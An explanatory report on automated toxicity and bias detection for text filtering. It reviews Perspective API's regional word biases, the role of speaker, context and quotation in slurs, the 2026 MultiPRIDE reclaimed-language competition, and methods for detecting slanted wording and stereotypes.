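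Some harmless words raised the toxicity score. "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17, but "You are a Tamilian!", which refers to people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, scored 0.74. Any threshold that catches the Hindi insult also flags the sentence about being Tamilian.

Ghosh and colleagues found these words with a method that needs no labelled tweets. They ran Perspective on 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and picked out words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. Each country's list had between 260 and 666 words. A word can be on a list because it raises the score or because people use it in abusive tweets. To separate the two cases, they replaced "person" with each listed noun or name in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and measured how much the score changed.

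Ghosh and colleagues then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, one group of words, including "muslim" and "feminist", raised Perspective's scores, but raters found them no more offensive than a group that barely affected the scores. Nigerian raters found the equivalent group, which included "feminist" and "africans" but also "junkie" and "maggot", more offensive than some of the words the researchers had expected to be worse. The raters weren't a cross-section of their countries, and the researchers warn that the Indian raters may overrepresent middle-class and upper-caste people, who may not know which words hurt others.

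These results come from tweets, and most of the examples are English sentences with a local word in them. They don't measure how well Perspective scores whole documents in Hindi. But a developer filtering Indian web pages in English would encounter the same words, and could delete pages about Muslims while keeping pages that insult journalists.

### What retraining fixed, and what newer classifiers do differently

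Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether retraining would help. They couldn't retrain Perspective, so they trained a similar classifier on public comments that Jigsaw had released, and tried three remedies for 120 words it misjudged. The first was to delete every training comment that contained any of the words. The second, similar to a method Garg and colleagues had proposed, was to replace the words with a blank. Both made the classifier worse at detecting toxicity and increased the bias on most measures. The third, extra training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word, changed very little.

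A classifier was biased against certain words even though they never appeared in its labelled training comments. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the bias came from the language model they built it on, which had already learned associations from a large amount of general text. Balancing the labelled comments doesn't remove those earlier associations, which may be why adding extra examples worked better for Dixon and colleagues, who were training an older type of network.

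*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a more thorough redesign by Jigsaw, which replaced separate, smaller networks for each language with a single model for all languages that reads text character by character. This lets it recognise an insult with a letter swapped for an asterisk and makes it better prepared for sentences that mix two languages. The new model outperformed strong competitors on tests of both, as well as on hate expressed with emoji, veiled toxicity and bias. The Hindi insult's score of 0.10 is older than this model, so the gap may have narrowed since.

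Other errors remained after the update. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a new set of difficult examples and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. Hartmann and colleagues report that the classifier can miss hate that depends on background knowledge, and that it scores German text higher than comparable text in other languages. Retraining seems to have helped most with problems visible in the text, such as disguised spelling and simple sentences that name a group, but it can't supply the missing information about who wrote a tweet and for whom.

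Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Users can keep their own copy, so it can't disappear or change without their knowledge. But its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's free moderation service uses thirteen categories instead of one general label, so developers can see more about why it flagged a text. As with Perspective, the company can change the model without changing its name.

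Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text. A developer who wants to keep reclaimed slurs can say so in the policy, without paying anyone to relabel thousands of comments. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but note that whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as toxic.

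## How speaker, audience, tone and quotation change the verdict

Slurs are the clearest argument against rules based only on the text, because the same word can be abuse from one person and a greeting from another.

### Speaker: where a slur gets its force

Philosophers disagree about what makes a slur offensive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* summarises Christopher Hom's view that the insult is part of the word's meaning. On this view "boche", an old slur for Germans, means roughly "someone who deserves bad treatment for being cruel, because of being German". Prejudiced institutions and practices fix that meaning, whatever the speaker feels, so someone who says "I love the boche, they're my favourite people" still insults Germans. When the targeted group reclaims a slur, Hom thinks, it builds a new practice around the word and so gives it a new, harmless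 meaning. A reclaimed slur would then have two meanings, like "bank", and a detector would have to work out which one the writer had in mind.

Robin Jeshion objects to Hom's view that slurs get their meaning from prejudiced institutions, because slurs help to create those institutions. Conditional sentences cause more trouble for Hom's view. "If any boche apply for the job, don't hire them" is insulting even if no Germans apply, in which case it attributes nothing to anyone. Hom replies that the sentence merely implies contempt. But speakers can normally withdraw what they imply, and Jeshion points out that adding "I don't mean anything derogatory" doesn't remove the insult here.

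Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore deny that slurs have any special insulting meaning. They hold that slurs are prohibited words that offend people who care about the prohibition. This explains why many speakers won't even quote the worst slurs and say "the N-word" instead. Critics reply that a prohibition doesn't explain how slurs spread prejudice. They also imagine a society so prejudiced that even the targeted group accepts its low status. Nobody there would prohibit the slurs, but the slurs would still demean people. The dispute continues, with Antony (2026) arguing that a slur offends because hearers recognise it as a particular word, and that this also explains why a reclaimed word still offends when someone uses it as a slur.

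Anderson and Lepore's theory is the most favourable to word lists, since it predicts that a slur can offend wherever it appears, even inside quotation marks. But the offence still depends on whether the hearers care about the prohibition on the word. In Hom's theory, it depends on which practice the speaker is taking part in, and a detector that reads only the word can't identify either the hearers' attitudes or the speaker's practice.

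Reclaimed slurs also differ in who can use them. Gay people reclaimed "queer" so thoroughly that any unprejudiced speaker can now use it, as in "queer studies". The N-word, often with a changed spelling, remains largely reserved for Black speakers, who use it to express camaraderie. A filter can usually allow words like "queer" without information about the author, but whether a word reserved for the group is acceptable depends on the author's identity.

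### Audience and tone

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes offending someone, which requires a person who takes offence, from demeaning a group, which can happen even if nobody is offended. A slur at a rally where everyone shares the prejudice demeans its targets, even though nobody present minds. If a journalist then posts a transcript online, the same words become offensive because they reach people they will hurt. The same can happen to friendly banter when a crawler copies it from a forum where everyone knew each other and strangers read it.

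A friendly tone takes the offence out of an ordinary insult more easily than out of a slur. "George is the most lovable bastard I know" is affectionate, but someone who says they love "the boche" still insults Germans. A detector that learned to ignore rude words in warm sentences would therefore miss many slurs, even though it would judge many ordinary insults correctly.

Irony can turn praise into an attack. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Wikipedia's talk pages, where a user replied "Great argument!" to a comment calling someone "inherently stupid". The reply would be a compliment on its own, but in that context it is probably mockery.

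Some insults contain neither a bad word nor irony. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, discuss a test conversation in which one person says they have just come home from a 12-hour working day and hate the hours. The other replies that they shouldn't have dropped out of school, then. Unlike the backhanded compliment, which contains the clue "for someone from your side of town", this reply has no clue in its wording and on its own could pass for someone's regret about their own life.

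### Quotation and counterspeech

Readers usually attribute a directly quoted insult to the person who first said it, but they often attribute an indirectly reported one to the reporter too. "Sue said that that asshole Steve is on time today" sounds as if the reporter also dislikes Steve. The mayor sentence is safe because the journalist put "a stupid cow" in quotation marks. If the article had read "The mayor apologised for what he told the stupid cow", readers would blame the journalist as well, although a word list would treat the two versions identically.

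Quotation makes less difference to the verdict when the quoted words are slurs. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) asked people whose gender falls outside social norms to judge posts containing slurs against them. When the annotators imagined that the author was an outsider, they were less likely to find a post harmful if it quoted the slur, recalled hearing it or objected to it, but they were also more often unsure.

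Counterspeech has to mention what it opposes. One post in the same collection uses a slur while telling straight film-makers to stop putting it in their scripts. Even counterspeech without slurs can look like abuse. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from its dataset in which a commenter complains that certain foreigners have ruined the environment at home and are now coming to do the same here. Someone replies by asking whether this reveals the commenter's "innate bigotry and racism". Of the annotators who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic, while none of those who also saw the complaint did.

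### The smallest possible error

Suppose the same text appears many times, and a fraction *p* of those uses offend. A rule that sees only the text must give the same verdict every time. If it flags the text, it is wrong about the harmless uses, a fraction 1 − *p*. If it lets the text through, it is wrong about the offensive ones, a fraction *p*. Its error rate therefore can't be lower than

min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

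If friends send a one-word message as a greeting 60 times in 100 and strangers send it as an insult the other 40 times, flagging it every time makes 60 mistakes and passing it every time makes 40. More training data can't bring the number below 40, because the greetings and insults have identical text. Passing a random 60% of the messages would be worse than passing them all, since on average it would let through 24 insults and flag 24 greetings, a total of 48 mistakes.

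A developer should sometimes choose a verdict that makes more mistakes, because some mistakes are worse than others. If letting an insult through counts as two penalty points and deleting a greeting counts as one, passing everything totals 80 points and flagging everything totals 60. The developer then has a reason to delete the word everywhere, even though the friends lose all their greetings.

Slurs differ widely in how well the word alone predicts whether a use is reclaimed. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, counted uses of slurs in the test posts for a competition on detecting reclaimed language. The Italian "ricchione", a slur for a gay man, was reclaimed in 14 posts and not in 15. A rule based only on the word would therefore misclassify at least 14 of the 29, or 48%. "Frocio", a similar slur, was reclaimed in 43 posts and not in 105, so the rule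 would misclassify at least 29%. The scrambled spelling "forcio" was reclaimed in all 32 posts where it appeared, so a rule could classify it perfectly. These shares don't show how Italians use the words in general, because the organisers searched for posts that also mentioned things like pride or rainbows. The posts without reclaimed use include neutral mentions as well as abuse.

For a whole collection, the minimum error is the average over all its texts:

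Σ *f*(*x*) · min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the share of the collection that consists of text *x*. This average is usually small because *p* is close to 0 or 1 for most texts, such as a recipe for lentil soup, which offends nobody, or a death threat, which is frightening from almost anyone. Suppose that *p* is 0.01 for 95% of the texts and 0.4 for the other 5%. The minimum error is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4, or just under 3%. A text-only rule could therefore be right 97% of the time, which is consistent with the argument from context. But the ambiguous 5% of texts would account for two thirds of the unavoidable mistakes. If most of those texts came from one community, so would most of those mistakes.

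Longer documents also contain much of their own context. The picnic sentence alone might come from someone mocking gay people, but a page that also has the club's name, directions and last year's photo captions leaves little doubt that it is sincere. The minimum error depends on how much text and context the rule is given, so it rises when developers score a page in short pieces, as Perspective's length limit forces them to do. Including the web address can lower it, because the one-word greeting is much more likely to be friendly on a gay rowing club's forum than under a newspaper article.

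Extra information can never raise the lowest possible error rate, since a perfect rule could ignore whatever didn't help. But it can make a real detector less accurate, because the detector has to learn how to use that information from a limited number of examples and can learn it badly.

### How often an earlier comment changes the verdict

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic. The groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments (5.2%). The group with context judged nine of these toxic, and the group without it judged the other four toxic.

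The effect looks small partly because hardly any of the comments were toxic. The two groups of annotators called 20 comments toxic between them, but agreed on only 7. Context therefore often mattered for the comments that a moderator might delete. These numbers are tiny, though, and some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement. The experiment had no second group judging the comments without context, which would have shown how much two groups differ when they see the same thing.

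Xenos and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the earlier study, repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from a public collection. Context changed the verdict for 5.3% of them, almost the same share as before, but the overall direction was different. On Wikipedia, context had made comments look more toxic overall. Here, with context, the share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for only 9.6%. The 2021 paper describes this as consistent with the earlier result, but the earlier paper reports the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that Wikipedia requires editors to be civil, so more of their hostility may be veiled and only show up in context.

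Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined why verdicts change. They used about 8,000 tweets that an earlier team had annotators label twice, three months apart, first alone and then with up to five preceding tweets. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of the changes were from toxic to harmless. One of the researchers read all 1,070 changed cases and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of them. In 21% the annotators had been wrong the first time, and in 10% they were wrong the second time, perhaps because they were misled by the earlier tweets. The remaining 14% were unclear either way. If that one reader's judgements are right, the verdict depended on context for about 6.6% of the tweets, which is close to the other two estimates.

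Of 250 cases examined more closely, 58% involved a neutral conversation, typically one in which somebody swore for emphasis. For example, one person cursed snakes in reply to news of a man found inside a python. Sarcasm explained 4% of the cases and quoting someone else 1%, so irony and quotation were rare in these tweets despite their importance in the theoretical argument.

All three studies added earlier comments but no information about the author. They also took their material from general discussion, where the verdict on a post rarely depends on who is speaking. The 5% to 7% figure therefore can't be applied to a forum where people use reclaimed slurs every day.

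### Whether classifiers make use of earlier comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested whether classifiers improve when given the previous comment. Pasting it in front of the comment raised Perspective's AUC from 0.79 to 0.82, a difference too small to rule out chance. Models that the researchers built to process both comments showed no consistent gain. But the test was unlikely to detect a moderate improvement, because only 1.5% of the comments annotated in context were toxic, which left about 30 toxic comments in each round of testing. The models also had very few examples from which to learn when an earlier comment matters.

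Xenos and colleagues found that giving Perspective the previous comment made no visible difference to its accuracy over all 10,000 comments. It clearly reduced the error on comments where context had changed the share of annotators who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points. Even so, Perspective did worse the more a comment depended on context, as one would expect of a classifier trained on labels from people who saw no context.

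They then trained a model to predict from a comment's text alone whether it depends on context, and it reached an AUC of 0.80. When they used it to pick 250 comments out of two million, clearly more of them depended on context than in a random 250. So a model may be able to flag a comment that needs context even when it can't tell whether the comment is an insult. A moderation team could use such a model to decide when to open the whole thread.

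Anuchitanukul and colleagues designed models that process the earlier comments separately before combining them with the new one. On the tweets, the best of these raised the F1 score only from 0.403 to 0.413. The tweets whose labels had changed remained very hard to classify, and the score on them rose from 0.194 to 0.220. Perspective, which was given only the tweet, flagged 97% of the harmless tweets in that set. Human annotators had made the same mistake with most of these harmless tweets before they saw the conversation.

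The largest gain came on Reddit posts that annotators had marked as abusive only in context, where a context-aware model scored 0.681 and a text-only model 0.562. Every post in that set was abusive, so the scores measure only how much abuse each model caught, about 52% and 39%, and a model that flagged everything would have scored a perfect 1. The context-aware model also did slightly better on the full Reddit collection, which was mostly harmless, so its gain didn't come simply from flagging more posts. All these experiments used models that are now five or six years old, so they are weak evidence of how well current language models interpret a thread. The shortage of context-dependent examples for training and testing is a problem for any model.

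### Telling a model who wrote the post

To measure the effect of the speaker, Dorn and colleagues started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They chose apparently harmless uses of slurs that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, and replaced the slur with a blank. This gave them 109 templates, which they filled with each of eight slurs. Two of six annotators judged each sentence twice, once as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author didn't.

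They found 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. If both kinds of author used a slur equally often, and their uses were harmful at these rates, a rule based only on the word would be wrong at least 49% of the time. A rule that also used the author's group could allow in-group uses and flag outsiders' uses, which would reduce the error to about 17%.

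The contrast comes partly from the instructions. Under the definition that annotators received, pejorative uses of a slur, attacks on a minority and stereotypes about a minority counted as harmful only if they came from an outsider. Only two criteria, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everybody, so annotators who followed the definition had to be more lenient with in-group authors. Even so, the 15.5% shows that belonging to the group didn't excuse everything. In-group posts were most likely to count as harmful when the author used the slur to label someone else.

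The researchers then tested three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, with and without a sentence stating whether the author belonged to the group. For in-group posts, the statement hardly helped Llama 2. Of the posts it flagged, 19% were harmful when it was given only the text and 18% when it was also given the statement. Flagging every post would have done almost as well by this measure, since about 15.5% were harmful. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised Llama 2's figure to 40%, but it also missed more of the harmful posts.

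The statement had much more effect when the author was an outsider than when the author belonged to the group. GPT-3.5 went from catching 64% of the harmful posts to 80%, and Llama 2 from 54% to 80%. A developer who gave such models identity information would catch more abuse but do much less to stop the filter from wrongly removing posts by members of the group.

The models did even worse on posts that made the author's identity obvious, for instance by saying "some of us" about the group. At most 19% of the posts they flagged in this subset were harmful. Harmful posts were rare here, which lowers that percentage for any detector that flags freely, but the models were clearly missing a clue that the annotators could see. The models also relied heavily on which slur a post used. Without information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language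 model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. This reliance fell as the researchers gave the models more context.

These three models are far behind those of 2026, so the study can't show how a current model would do. A more recent competition gives some indication.

### Guessing who wrote it: the 2026 MultiPRIDE competition

Ferrando and colleagues ran MultiPRIDE as part of an Italian evaluation campaign for language software. Nineteen teams took part, and their systems had to decide whether posts in Italian, Spanish and English used LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way. One task gave the systems only the post, and another, for Italian and Spanish, added the writer's short profile biography. The organisers expected the biographies to help because reclamation depends so much on who is writing.

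Adding biographies lowered the scores of 15 of the 24 systems that ran both with and without them, counting the organisers' own baseline. The largest gain was about 0.03 on an F1 score averaged over reclaimed and other uses, and the largest loss was 0.15. The best Italian score rose from 0.898 to 0.902, while the best Spanish score fell from 0.778 to 0.738. A system built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a recent commercial model, won the English task, which had no biographies. With biographies, its score rose by 0.013 in Italian and fell by 0.011 in Spanish.

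Teams whose scores dropped blamed the biographies. Many contained only a few words, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't show whether it is acceptable for the author to use a slur. A rule that could use the author's identity would have an advantage, but biographies often don't reveal it.

Disagreement over the labels is another limitation. Five annotators judged each post, and the majority decided its label. Their agreement score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The best text-only scores fell in the same order, to 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. If annotators can barely agree on what counts as reclaimed, a system that used the biography well might not score higher for it.

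One team tried to recover the missing information by guessing it. In Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, the process has three steps. First, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 reads a tweet and its author's biography and answers whether the author belongs to the LGBT community. It said yes for about 40% of the examples. Second, the researchers train a smaller model to reproduce those answers, so that it learns which features of a text suggest membership. Third, they combine this model with another that concentrates on how the tweet uses the slur. Each model turns the input into a list of numbers, *h*(user) and *h*(text), and the system blends the two:

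*h* = *g* · *h*(text) + (1 − *g*) · *h*(user)

The weights *g*, each between 0 and 1, vary from post to post, so the system can rely on the guess about the author for one post and on the wording for another.

Guessing about the author didn't improve the verdicts. In the researchers' own tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian, against 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that read the same text, and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the official Italian results, the combined system scored about 0.04 below the organisers' baseline. It also labelled some plainly hostile tweets as reclaimed, including one that used a slur for gay people and hoped the coronavirus would clean up among them. The researchers suspect the guess about the author may sometimes have outweighed the wording.

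Nobody checked DeepSeek's answers against what the writers would say about themselves. The second model reproduced those answers with F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.78, but these scores only measure how well it imitates DeepSeek. The prompt told DeepSeek to consider how people write and anything else it found relevant, which encourages stereotyping. The system could fail to protect a gay man who writes about football and never mentions his identity, while protecting a troll who adds a rainbow flag to his profile.

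Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks of stereotyping and misclassification, and the problems of privacy and consent. They say they use the labels only to train the model, treat them as signs of affiliation or solidarity, and publish no results about individuals. But in their prompt they ask the model directly whether the person belongs to the community. A platform that ran such a system would be estimating the sexual orientation of everyone who posts, including people who keep it secret for their own safety. The system didn't improve accuracy, and a small improvement wouldn't justify doing this.

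Asking authors is more respectful than guessing, but it works only on a platform where they can answer. Whoever wrote a web page that a crawler copied years ago won't be available.

### What annotators should record, and what a web page lacks

A contextual annotation should record who is speaking, to whom, what was said before, the purpose and the setting. Most datasets record none of this. In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed ten public collections of abusive or toxic text, and in seven of them annotators saw only the text.

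Dorn and colleagues' scheme covers the speaker and the purpose. Annotators judged each post twice, once as if an in-group member had written it and once as if an outsider had, and noted whether the text revealed which was more likely. Two annotators with a background in computational linguistics also marked how each post used the slur, choosing one or more of twelve categories that include quotation, counterspeech, sarcasm and self-description. The scheme doesn't cover the addressee, the earlier conversation or the setting, so it wouldn't help with "Great argument!"

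Some of the missing information is easier to find on a web page than other kinds.

| What to record | What it helps to distinguish | How often crawled web text supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Reclaimed use from abuse | Often missing, unless the author mentions it |
| Addressee | Teasing a friend from attacking a stranger | Usually missing, except in forum threads |
| Preceding text | Sarcasm and counterspeech from sincere remarks | Usually present in articles, less reliably in comments |
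| Purpose | Reporting an insult from making one | Readers can often infer it from the whole page |
| Setting | A community's own forum from a public argument | The web address gives a clue |

Cleaning can remove context that was on the original page. C4's rules on line length and punctuation would delete most usernames and headings in a forum thread, leaving a series of remarks with no sign of where one speaker stops and the next begins. A developer who wants to judge such text in context has to save the thread structure and web address before cleaning.

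More context isn't always better for annotators. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed people several earlier comments, people tended to ignore them all. The researchers therefore cut the context to one earlier comment and the title. They got people to read that comment by asking whether it was less, more or equally toxic compared with the one they were rating.

If the speaker is unknown, annotators can still give both verdicts that Dorn and colleagues asked for. The mayor sentence would probably get the same verdict whoever wrote it, so a filter could always treat it the same way. The verdicts on the picnic sentence might differ, since an outsider could be writing it as a joke at gay people's expense. The annotator would then record that the decision depends on the author, and the developer could look for the rest of the page before deleting anything.

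## Finding bias: slanted wording, stereotypes and what a corpus leaves out

A text can be biased without offending anyone. Researchers learn to detect slanted wording from sentences that people have corrected or labelled. They test for stereotypes with pairs of sentences, and they use counts across a whole collection to find uneven portrayals of a group.

### Slanted wording: learning from Wikipedia's corrections

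Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to represent "fairly, proportionately, and as far as possible without bias" the significant views that reliable sources have published. The site keeps every earlier version of an article, so researchers can compare a sentence before and after an editor made it more neutral. For *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected 7,464 articles whose neutrality editors had disputed. They kept the 16,819 short edits that editors had explained by mentioning the policy.

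In a sample of 100 edits, 57 corrected framing bias, meaning words that take a side or add praise or blame. One editor replaced "McMansions" with "homes", and another replaced "liberated" with "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces in Jerusalem. The other 43 corrected epistemological bias, which makes a claim seem more or less certain than it is. An editor changed "revealed" to "indicated" in a sentence about research on meditation, because "revealed" takes the finding for granted. "Claimed", by contrast, casts doubt on what follows.

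The same phrase can introduce bias in one article and correct it in another. One editor removed "pointed out" from an article about a conspiracy theory, while another added "points out" to a sentence in which a writer calls slavery horrible and cruel. The phrase implies that what follows is true, so whether it is neutral depends on whether people accept the claim, which a detector can't determine from the phrase alone.

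Recasens and colleagues trained a model to find the word that an editor had changed in a sentence. For each word, the model checks whether it is on lists of doubtful, emphatic or emotional terms, looks at two words on either side, and estimates the probability that the word is the biased one. On 230 test sentences, the model's top choice was correct 34% of the time. The most common choice among ten crowdworkers was correct 37% of the time, or on only seven more sentences. Wikipedia's list of words to avoid found the right word 10% of the time.

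Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, gathered a much larger collection of about 180,000 sentence pairs and trained a neural network that takes the whole sentence as input. It picked the word that the editor had changed in 76% of test sentences, compared with 62% for a model using the 2013 features and 54% for crowdworkers. The researchers' rewriting system, which uses this network, kept "dominant" in a report of a boxer's performance but deleted it from a phrase about "dominant peoples".

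These scores are less impressive than they look. Every test sentence came from an edit in which someone had fixed a fault by changing one word, so the tests don't show how often the detectors would flag neutral sentences. Fewer than a third of the pairs in the larger collection are one-word edits, and Pryzant and colleagues think these are probably among the simplest cases.

Wikipedia's idea of neutrality also doesn't suit most of the web. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) considers such classifiers suitable for judging tone within Wikipedia, but warns that differences between Wikipedia and other sources may be only stylistic. A food blog that promises "the best lentil soup you'll ever eat" breaks the policy, but few people would want to remove it from training data for that reason.

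### Slanted wording: news sentences and trained readers

News is closer to ordinary web text, but it has no public record of corrections, so researchers have to pay people to label it. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of 3,700 sentences on controversial topics from 14 American news outlets. The annotators, whom the researchers call experts, were master's students. They followed detailed guidelines and met weekly for the first three weeks to explain their decisions.

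Crowdworkers had already labelled 1,700 of the sentences. They called 60% of these biased, while the students called 44% biased. The agreement score was 0.39 among the students and 0.21 among the crowdworkers. The students' higher agreement may mean that they had become better at recognising bias, or that they had learned to share the researchers' view of it.

The best classifier that Spinde and colleagues trained on these labels had an F1 score of 0.80. Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, reached 0.85 with a small model. When they tested it without further training on BASIL, another set of labelled American news, its score fell to 0.70. The scores of the three other models they had trained on BABE fell by 16 to 21 points.

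The two datasets cover different events and define bias differently. BABE counts biased word choice, while BASIL also counts the selection of facts that sway readers. The arrest sentence has no loaded words, so a detector trained on BABE has little to detect. BASIL's annotators might have marked it as biased if the man's mental illness had nothing to do with the shooting. Fahs and colleagues can't separate the effect of the different definitions from that of the different articles, and conclude that a good score on BABE isn't evidence that a model can detect media bias in general.

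### Language models as judges of neutrality

A language model can work from the written neutrality policy instead of learning from thousands of labelled sentences. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Seeing Like an AI*, giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium samples of 300 Wikipedia edits, half biased and half corrected. The best combination of model and instructions was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models Wikipedia's full rules made no significant difference compared with just asking whether an edit was neutral.

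The models also made different mistakes. GPT-3.5 called 83% of the edits biased when given no examples, while Mistral Medium called too many neutral. A developer who switched from one to the other would in effect change the standard of neutrality, even if the written policy stayed the same.

GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences than the models were at detecting them. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes that the editors hadn't. Crowdworkers who compared the rewrites tended to find GPT-4's more neutral than the editors'. Better grammar and style may explain some of this preference, but it also suggests that the public and experienced editors mean different things by "neutral". In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors complained that text from language models often broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy by sounding too positive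 or promotional.

Those three models are now old. Results for newer ones are mixed, partly because the tasks differ:

| Study | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) | GPT-5 sorts news by whom it is biased against, if anyone | 55% correct; agreement score 0.34 |
| *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) | GPT-5.2 labels the ideological bias of articles and summaries | 79% accuracy in a check on 100 texts by two human annotators |
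| Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT* | Six models look for manipulative passages in 50 news articles | Close to human agreement on what an article contains, far below it on where |

The 55% isn't comparable with the 63% for Wikipedia edits, because GPT-5 had more than two categories to choose from. It tended to answer "Unbiased" when a case was subtle. The 79% in the browser study is for the political leaning of whole articles and summaries, which is probably easier to recognise than a slanted sentence.

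Fettach and De Bie tested whether models can point to the passage that causes a problem. Two annotators marked nine kinds of passage that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, such as an expert's title used in place of evidence. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, were given ten example articles. They scored 0.64 to 0.69 at identifying which kinds an article contained, while the annotators scored 0.75 when compared with each other. At locating the passages, the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators 0.50.

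The models' errors resemble those of a word list. In one article without any manipulative passages, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll as unfairly negative and a fact attributed to a public health agency as an appeal to authority. The models had only a one-line definition of each kind of passage, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might bring the models' labels closer to the annotators'. But a developer who deleted everything these models marked would also delete a lot of ordinary reporting.

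None of these studies repeats the Wikipedia test, so they don't show how far a current model would improve on 63%. Current models can at least give fairly consistent ratings. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), several language models rated articles from Wikipedia and its AI-written rival for neutrality, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt. This consistency doesn't show that the ratings are right, or that a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy is the fairest way to compare Wikipedia with a competitor.

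### Stereotypes: tests with paired sentences

Neutral language can contain a stereotype. Among 500 sentence pairs that Pryzant and colleagues sorted by hand, about 12% involved an assumption about a group, as in "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." Here "his" implies that programmers are men, whereas in "The lead programmer spent his career in Leeds" it only refers to one man.

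The usual tests for stereotypes examine a trained model instead of its training text. They use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as these invented ones:

- My grandmother couldn't work out how to use the phone.
- My grandson couldn't work out how to use the phone.

CrowS-Pairs, a test that Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, measures stereotyping in language models, which assign probabilities to sentences. It has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of stereotype, including race, gender and age. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words but describe different people, such as a "grandmother" and a "grandson". The test compares the probability the model gives to the shared words in each sentence. The score is the percentage of pairs in which that probability is higher for the more stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is 50%.

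Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined CrowS-Pairs and three similar tests and found that it was often unclear what counted as a stereotype, or what harm a preference for one sentence in a pair would show. Some pairs compared groups that aren't alternatives, such as a race and a nationality. Others changed more than the group, so a model might prefer one sentence for its grammar. Some contained no meaningful stereotype, and some stated facts, which a model can prefer because they are accurate. For example, a model could correctly expect kilts more at a wedding in Edinburgh than at one in Lima.

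Faulty pairs can make the score almost meaningless. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60 of 100 pairs, but 40 of the pairs are faulty. If all 40 faulty pairs are among those 60, the model prefers the stereotyped sentence in only 20 of the 60 sound pairs, or 33%. If none are, it does so in all 60 sound pairs. A score of 60% could therefore come from a model that usually prefers the other sentence in sound pairs or from one that always prefers the stereotyped one.

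Even with perfect pairs, a biased model can score 50%. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypes about women and men, a model that prefers every stereotype about women and rejects every one about men would get that score. The CrowS-Pairs team now warns on its project page that the test may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models.

Even with a better test, a developer still wouldn't know which texts to remove. The test could show that a model associates old age with confusion, but the association might come from thousands of harmless stories about grandmothers confused by their phones.

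### A hundred accurate profiles

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 short biographies, 100 of them of engineers. All are accurate and politely written. Of the engineers, 95 are men.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other people | 405 | 495 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a corpus describes mostly male engineers, a filter that judges one sentence at a time would miss the imbalance, since "He designed the bridge in 1974" is as true and neutral as "She designed the tunnel in 1981". It would keep both sentences, but a simple count could show that only 5% of the engineers are women.

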